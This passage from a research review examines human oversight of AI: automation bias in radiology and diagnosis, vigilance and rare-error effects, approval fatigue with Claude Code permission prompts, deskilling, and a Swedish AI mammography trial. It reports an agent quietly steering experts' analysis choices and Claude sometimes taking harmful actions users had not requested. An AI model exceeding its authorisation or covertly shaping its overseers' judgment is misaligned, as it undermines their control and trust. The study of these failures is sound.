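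### Does experience protect a reviewer?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested whether radiologists notice when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists of differing experience each read 50 mammograms and assigned a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

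| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the wrong suggestions as the beginners, but still missed over half. The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only when the AI was right would not learn which of them could catch its errors. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone, and some of the images they got wrong may have been difficult even without a wrong suggestion.

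The benefit of experience varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans, nine readers rated cases with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless features that resemble an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers judged the case unremarkable in 19 of 30 such readings without the AI but in only seven with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one cautious expert could account for much of the difference.

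Requarth describes an older experiment with the opposite result for the best readers. Fifty professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas, and the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Their accuracy could suffer most when the software left a cancer unmarked, because they would often have found it on their own.

### Doctors and an AI that gradually failed

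In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions were scattered among right ones. A system can also deteriorate, for example after a software fault or a change in the patients it is used for. A trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), tested whether doctors would notice such a decline. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, and nearly half reported no professional experience.

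Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In fact, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

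Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half first gave their own answer and their confidence in it, and could then revise it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which requires reviewers to think before they accept an AI answer. The researchers expected it to help people reject wrong advice.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI got every case wrong in the last block, so participants corrected 58% of its errors. Those who saw the AI's answer first corrected 65%, while those who made their own judgment first corrected only 52%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

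Among the people who judged first, initial answers about heart murmurs stayed about equally accurate throughout. Once the AI began to fail, these answers were more accurate than the final ones, because people often had the right answer and gave it up. They also became less confident in their initial answers, despite the steady accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants, having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, took disagreement as a sign that they themselves were wrong.

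Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported it.

The AI's decline was steep, and real faults may be slower or come and go, which would probably make them harder to notice. The blocks also always came in the same order, so the trial can't separate the effect of the decline from the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block. Cognitive forcing has worked better in some other studies. But this trial shows that recording a first judgment is not enough if reviewers abandon it as soon as the AI gives a different answer.

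### Wrong advice from language models

A heart-sound classifier gives a one-word answer, but a language model can also give reasons, and plausible reasons may make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

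Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% across all six cases, while those given the altered advice, which contained errors in three of the cases, scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by roughly twice as much, between 23 and 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and use their usual references.

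Both groups had AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and does not measure how well the doctors would have done alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) accepts that wrong advice misled AI-trained doctors. But Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, which cannot establish how large or lasting the harm is.

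Machine advice may also affect doctors' decisions more than their observations. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. Their BI-RADS grades became only slightly less accurate, and the decline could have been due to chance, but their decisions about what to do next became significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate, so an audit that checked only the grades would have missed most of the damage.

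### Analysts who took the agent's side

Many professional decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) presented a trial that tested who makes such decisions when an expert works with an AI agent. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes 50 professionals experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out whether one thing causes another. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They estimated the effect of an advice programme on the cooperative's farms and recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

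The analysis required four choices, and a competent analyst could defend either option in each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to adjust for differences between farms at one level or compare their changes over time;
- whether to estimate the effect for all members or only for farms that had enrolled;
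- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. Because a coin flip decided which side the agent took, they would have agreed with it 50% of the time if it had had no influence. An option's share of the choices was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip therefore settled about seven choices in ten, and the analysts would have made the rest the same way whichever side the agent took.

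In 77% of the decisions studied in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet, so the agent supplied the first one. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, so few would have switched without its objection.

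The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Its preference for expanding or ending the programme changed the share of analysts who recommended that option by 17 points, and a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the trial could not measure a moderate effect precisely. The earlier choices of method may matter more. In an unplanned analysis, the sides the agent was assigned on the four methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. So an agent could have influenced the final decision without ever mentioning it, by changing how the analyst measured crop yields.

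When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's views. The analysts remembered most of the choices they had made, so forgetting does not explain the omission. A manager who asked them whether AI had shaped their conclusions would have received sincere but misleading answers.

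The trial used one task and invented data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent instructed to take a side may also be more persuasive than an ordinary one. However, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so ordinary users also deal with an agent that consistently favours certain options.

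This is a problem for offices that rely on a second opinion. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a "false consensus". If two analysts work separately with the same agent and choose the same method, they may agree only because the agent tends toward that method. In that case, the second analysis is not an independent check, even if the analysts never speak to each other.

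### Is it a mistake to defer?

A person who accepts a wrong answer from a usually correct system may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Skitka's students responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it. Those with the aid got about 11 more correct on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 it did not. If students kept behaving the same way, the aid would improve the total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. Experiments on automation bias often use far more errors than a good system would make in practice, so they can measure how people respond to errors but not how much harm those responses do over a normal week.

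The Anthropic trial also found benefits from using the agent. According to IT之家, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who let the agent choose between two defensible measures of yield, and avoided a serious mistake in the code as a result, gained more than they gave up.

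Even the heart-sound participants had reason to defer. Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 75% of recordings, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really were 96% accurate, only one of them would be right on 27 of every 100 recordings, and on 24 of those it would be the AI. The doctor should therefore accept the AI's answer when they disagree, because it would be right eight times out of nine. When the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the doctor is right in three disagreements out of four and should stop deferring.

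The doctors mistakenly kept using the first calculation after the AI had changed. They didn't need to know the correct diagnoses to notice the change. On the same assumptions, a doctor would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on two or three recordings in ten, with a 50% accurate AI on five, and with an AI that was always wrong on seven or eight. The participants who judged first could have seen the disagreements become more frequent, but most took them as evidence that they themselves were wrong.

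It can be rational to defer to a system without checking each answer if someone checks that the system is still reliable enough. This is hard for an individual reviewer, because one doctor sees few cases and rarely learns the true diagnosis soon afterwards. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can track results across many patients.

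Another objection applies only to the analysts. Both options were defensible, so no analyst who followed the agent was wrong, and the 86% is not an error rate. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that research on over-reliance usually assumes a correct answer, which their trial deliberately lacked. An analyst who saw little difference between two measures might reasonably have taken whichever one the agent had ready.

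That defence is convincing for a single choice of method but weaker for the whole analysis, because the choices together affected whether the cooperative would keep a programme. The cooperative hired an analyst for that judgment and could have obtained the model's default choices without one. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will not notice this kind of influence, because each choice is acceptable by itself.

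### People also reject good advice

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would improve the result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term with *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people forgave human errors more easily than a machine's. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

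*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists both tendencies as risks when people work with AI. The chest X-ray radiologists who gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and the cardiologists who overruled correct warnings of severe disease, lost accuracy through the second. Sánchez describes another possible case, a randomised trial in which doctors worked through open-ended diagnostic problems. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Rejecting good advice may not explain the whole gap, since a doctor who asks the model a poor question may never see its best answer.

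The same people can reject correct AI answers and accept wrong ones within one session. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the participants, with its help, were right only 81% of the time. They must have changed at least 9.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. By the last block, they were accepting 42% of its wrong answers. A general warning to trust the AI less might have improved their results in the last block, but it would probably have worsened them in the first.

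## What do repetition, rare errors and long reliance do to a reviewer?

The heart-sound trial covered 40 recordings, and the analysts worked with their agent for about an hour. A refund clerk, by contrast, may approve AI decisions all day for years. Over that time, the clerk's attention can fade, and errors can become so rare that the clerk stops expecting them. After hundreds of similar approvals, clicking "approve" can become a habit. If the AI does the work for long enough, the clerk may also lose the skill needed to recognise a mistake.

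### Attention during a long session

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a pointer that moved in regular steps, like the hand of a clock. Observers watched it for two hours and had to report the rare moments when it jumped two steps instead of one. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it ever since.

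*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay closer attention had no effect, which suggests that reminding reviewers to be careful after they miss errors may not help.

Psychologists still disagree about what gets worse when a reviewer starts missing more errors. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a signal from everything else, from criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. A reviewer who becomes less sensitive or adopts a stricter criterion will miss more errors, but the stricter criterion also means the reviewer overrides fewer correct outputs. The reviewer may also have lapses, approving whatever is on the screen while looking away or thinking about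 something else.

Two papers from 1963 disagreed, one finding a stricter criterion and the other lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe a later challenge by Thomson and colleagues, who pointed out that observers in many laboratory tasks hardly ever report a signal that isn't there. Because these false alarms can't become much rarer, a stricter criterion changes only the number of missed signals, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

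To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added decoys that named animals without four legs. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, they found that people had become less willing to report a target (a stricter criterion) but no worse at telling targets from decoys (sensitivity). Critics replied that this challenge to the idea of falling sensitivity ignored much of the older evidence. But Hemmerich and colleagues report that newer analyses also point to a stricter criterion and lapses of attention. If so, a clerk at the end of a long session is still able to recognise a wrong decision, but is less willing to object or has stopped reading.

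Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four that had looked for it in real work. They examined the breast-screening results of 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts from a pool of 360 had read each woman's mammograms.

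The experts found the same share of cancers however long they had been reading, up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. As they went on, their reading time fell from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Since they still found as many cancers, the recalls they avoided were mostly false alarms. The order of the cases does not explain the trend, because in half of the original trial the second expert read each batch in reverse, and recalls still fell as the session went on.

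In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' cancer detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases of a session, but their false recalls also fell by 19%. Because cancer is rare, they avoided about 50 false recalls for each additional cancer they missed. This pattern would be expected if radiologists required stronger evidence before recalling a woman as the session went on.

Neither study closely matches an approval queue. The mammogram readers set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted to, whereas Mackworth's pointer moved on whether or not the observer was ready. A clerk with a quota of one claim every two minutes is somewhere between the two. Tired readers could stop, so we can't tell from the English data how well they would have done if they had been made to continue. The readers also judged the images themselves instead of approving an answer.

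### Errors so rare that people stop finding them

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even with unlimited time for each case. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those from an airport baggage scanner. According to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers, people give up each search sooner.

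Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare target just after pressing the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
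| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Letting participants correct their answers removed most of the effect. But the participants usually answered within three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and so doubted that rarity had much to do with the cancers that radiologists miss.

A hospital study suggested that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer, but they were added so gradually that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven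 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people may try harder when they know someone is testing them. A cleaner comparison is almost impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, cites studies that found the same effect in airport screeners and in drivers looking for road hazards, and describes it as hard to reduce.

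How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The items looked different from one another, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

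When the refund office replaces the model that gets 10% of claims wrong with the one that gets 1% wrong, each of its ten clerks goes from seeing about 100 errors a week to about ten. If one error in 50 is a particular kind of forgery, a clerk now sees one about every five weeks.

A clerk who responds by demanding more evidence before objecting is doing something sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the clerk should change the AI's decision only when

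likelihood ratio > (1 − e)/e × (cost of a false override)/(cost of a missed error)

Here e is the AI's error rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence in the file would be if the AI were wrong than if it were right. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 9 for the old model and 99 for the new one. A smudged date that justified overruling the old model may be too weak to justify overruling the new one.

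However, a missed error and a false override seldom cost the same. In the earlier example they cost $500 and $40, which lowers the threshold for the new model to about 8. A clerk who knows how often the AI is right but ignores what its errors cost will demand more than twelve times as much evidence as the office should require. Evans and colleagues similarly argue that being slow to report unlikely things serves people well in ordinary life but may not suit cancer screening.

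Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but the better model is still worth buying. Suppose the clerks miss 19% of the old model's errors and 30% of the new one's, as people did in the search experiments at those frequencies. They let through 190 of the old model's 1,000 weekly errors, but only 30 of the new model's 100. Even if they caught none of the new model's errors, fewer would go undetected than with the old model. But with the new model, the clerks catch 70 errors a week instead of 810 for the same wages.

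They may also examine fewer claims closely. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* treats less checking as a logical response to advice that has long been reliable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on systems that were more accurate, but by less than the extra accuracy justified. A clerk may check too few claims to find the rare errors and still overrule the AI too often on the claims they do check.

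A vote among several reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because rarity makes them all more reluctant to object. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining the answers of up to seven people usually reduced both misses and false alarms compared with individual answers. But in one experiment, where only 10% of the images were targets and individuals missed more than half of them, the group did no better. If three clerks each independently miss 60% of a rare kind of error, at least two of them will miss it 65% of the time, so a majority vote does worse than one clerk.

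### Hundreds of requests to approve

A reviewer who gets many requests soon learns which answer is nearly always right. For example, Sánchez describes a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 88% of the time.

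To find out whether doctors have stopped reading drug interaction warnings, the hospital would have to check whether they still act on the ones that matter. A high override rate alone doesn't show this, as with the radiologists' rejections of reported blood clots.

By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that constant clicking led to approval fatigue. In auto mode, the company's alternative, a second AI model checks each action, blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and lets the rest go ahead.

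Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compared this automated check with human approval. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

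Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other had let through, so the full breakdown follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check, so that either could stop a command, would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The 5% figure is imprecise because it rests on six refusals, but it suggests that the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands.

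Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, and the automated check showed no such decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

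Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it can't explain most of the failures. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. Some may not have understood what the command would do, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could cause damage, problems that a rest break would not have fixed.

The setting probably made the testers look like worse reviewers than many real users are. They had none of their own code at risk and were working for pay on someone else's project. An engineer about to change a live customer database has more reason to read the command. Anthropic still advises people to review such high-stakes changes personally. It also wrote in its earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

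Anthropic sells Claude Code and was announcing a new default, so it had an interest in the result. It also reported that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The planted commands may also have been easier for the software to catch because they were clearly dangerous. In the earlier account, the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions at the company, where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked to "clean up" some work, the check treated the request as permission to overwrite the work's history.

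Catch rates also leave out false overrides. The earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The company gives no such figure for the testers, so readers can't tell which kind of review led to fewer wrong decisions overall. But human review would need far fewer false overrides to make up for missing six of every seven dangerous commands.

In Anthropic's data from ordinary use, users approve 97% of requests about single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people look more closely at plans, and they may well do so, since plans appear less often and are easier to read than commands. But users can also reject a harmless plan because they want a different feature or have thought of a better approach, and a single command gives them fewer such reasons to object. The approval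 rate for commands may also be close to correct because most commands are safe, and a careful user would approve 98% of them if 2% deserved refusal.

Many users have switched off part of the check. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off. An organisation that counts only the requests people answer would miss these sessions, in which Claude can act without approval.

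Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier work. Another AI model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode.

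### Losing the skill to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when engineers automate most of an operator's work. The operator keeps the tasks that the engineers could not automate and has the tiring job of monitoring the rest. Without the routine work, the operator gets little practice, yet still has to take over when rare, difficult problems arise. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated systems therefore need more training than before. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, whose users have to judge work that they no longer do themselves.

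The best-known evidence of such deskilling in medicine comes from four Polish centres that introduced software for colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

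Sánchez reports on 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% when they worked without it afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients in the second period. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had measured.

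The study can't show that the software caused the fall, because nobody assigned doctors or patients at random and there was no comparison group of centres without the software. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres. Sánchez treats the finding as an early warning, and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after routine use of AI.

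Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and so searched less carefully when it was off. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. A doctor could probably break the habit of waiting within days, while a lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help to show which had happened.

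There is also good evidence that the software helps while it is on. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Suppose a clinic gained as much as in these trials when it used the software and lost six percentage points when it did not. It would still find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 30% of procedures on the first trial's figures, or 41% on the second's. This is only a rough guide, because the trials took place elsewhere and most of the extra adenomas in the first were small. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

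A reviewer's unaided performance, though, matters even when the software is always on, because the software will sometimes fail to mark an adenoma and the patient then depends on the doctor's own search. A hospital's overall detection rate could rise while its doctors became worse at catching what the software misses.

The colonoscopy study also shows that keeping people in charge does not guarantee that they keep their skills. The doctors ran the procedure and made every decision, so this was AI in the loop, but their skill at the step the software had taken over may have declined. In the clerk-led refund office, clerks decide every claim, so they would keep their judgment of customers' reasons. They could still become worse at spotting altered receipts if the software always checked those first. In the AI-led office, they would get little practice at either.

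Evidence from outside medicine is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. That measure does not show whether they became worse at writing or at noticing a model's mistakes. In the heart-sound trial, the accuracy of people's first answers held steady, which is mild evidence against an immediate loss of skill, but a single session is far too short to test the effects of long use.

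Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never develop the skill. A study that compares the same workers before and after the software arrives can't detect this, because new workers have no earlier performance to compare. A clerk hired by the AI-led refund office next year may approve thousands of decisions without ever having decided a claim alone.

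## What happens when AI is added to a process that people already run?

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on this question, because radiologists ran the process long before AI arrived and hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Radiologists discuss the difficult scans at a consensus meeting and decide which women to recall for further tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. The second radiologist therefore reads nearly 2,300 scans for each additional cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

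In this process, AI can sort the scans before anyone reads them, mark suspicious areas, replace the second reader, or warn a radiologist who has just cleared a suspicious scan.

### How the Swedish trial sorted scans

The MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues describe, screened women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the woman to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

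The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Showing the score first was deliberate. Lång and colleagues expected that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a scan was low-risk, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. The score also changed how rare cancer was among the scans in front of them, as the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group show:

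| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist therefore read only 7% of the scans, but these contained 85% of the cancers found. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and cancer was no longer rare among these scans.

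In the full trial, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans the software had flagged as extra high risk, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Of the first 490, they recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls by 35%. Hernström and colleagues credit the radiologists with keeping false alarms low, which is fair if few of those 301 women had a cancer that further tests would have found.

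### No worse than two readers, but was it better?

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
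|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

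With AI added, radiologists did 44% less reading. They recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so the extra recalls included few false alarms.

Before the trial, the researchers decided that the new process would count as no worse if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit was just under 20%, so the new process met that standard. An increase of 18% would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

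The trial did not show that the new process was better on interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 41% of the time. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless said that AI "reduces" breast cancer diagnoses by 12% in the following years. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly called the reduction nonsignificant.

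The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance but harder to interpret. Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including cancers that would never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis). The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If all 76 additional cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

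Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the difference could be chance. The rest must be cancers that AI helped to find earlier or cancers that would never have caused trouble. Hernström and colleagues found encouraging signs that many were worth finding, since 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive. Kristina Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team plans to study the next screening round, which should show whether the AI group has fewer cancers left to find. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast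 cancer.

The result may also depend on how Swedish double reading works. In the trial's region, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, so the second reading is not a fully independent check. Removing a second reader who can't see the first assessment might do more harm. All the reading was done at one centre, with 16 mostly experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. The trial tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

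### A warning after the radiologist has decided

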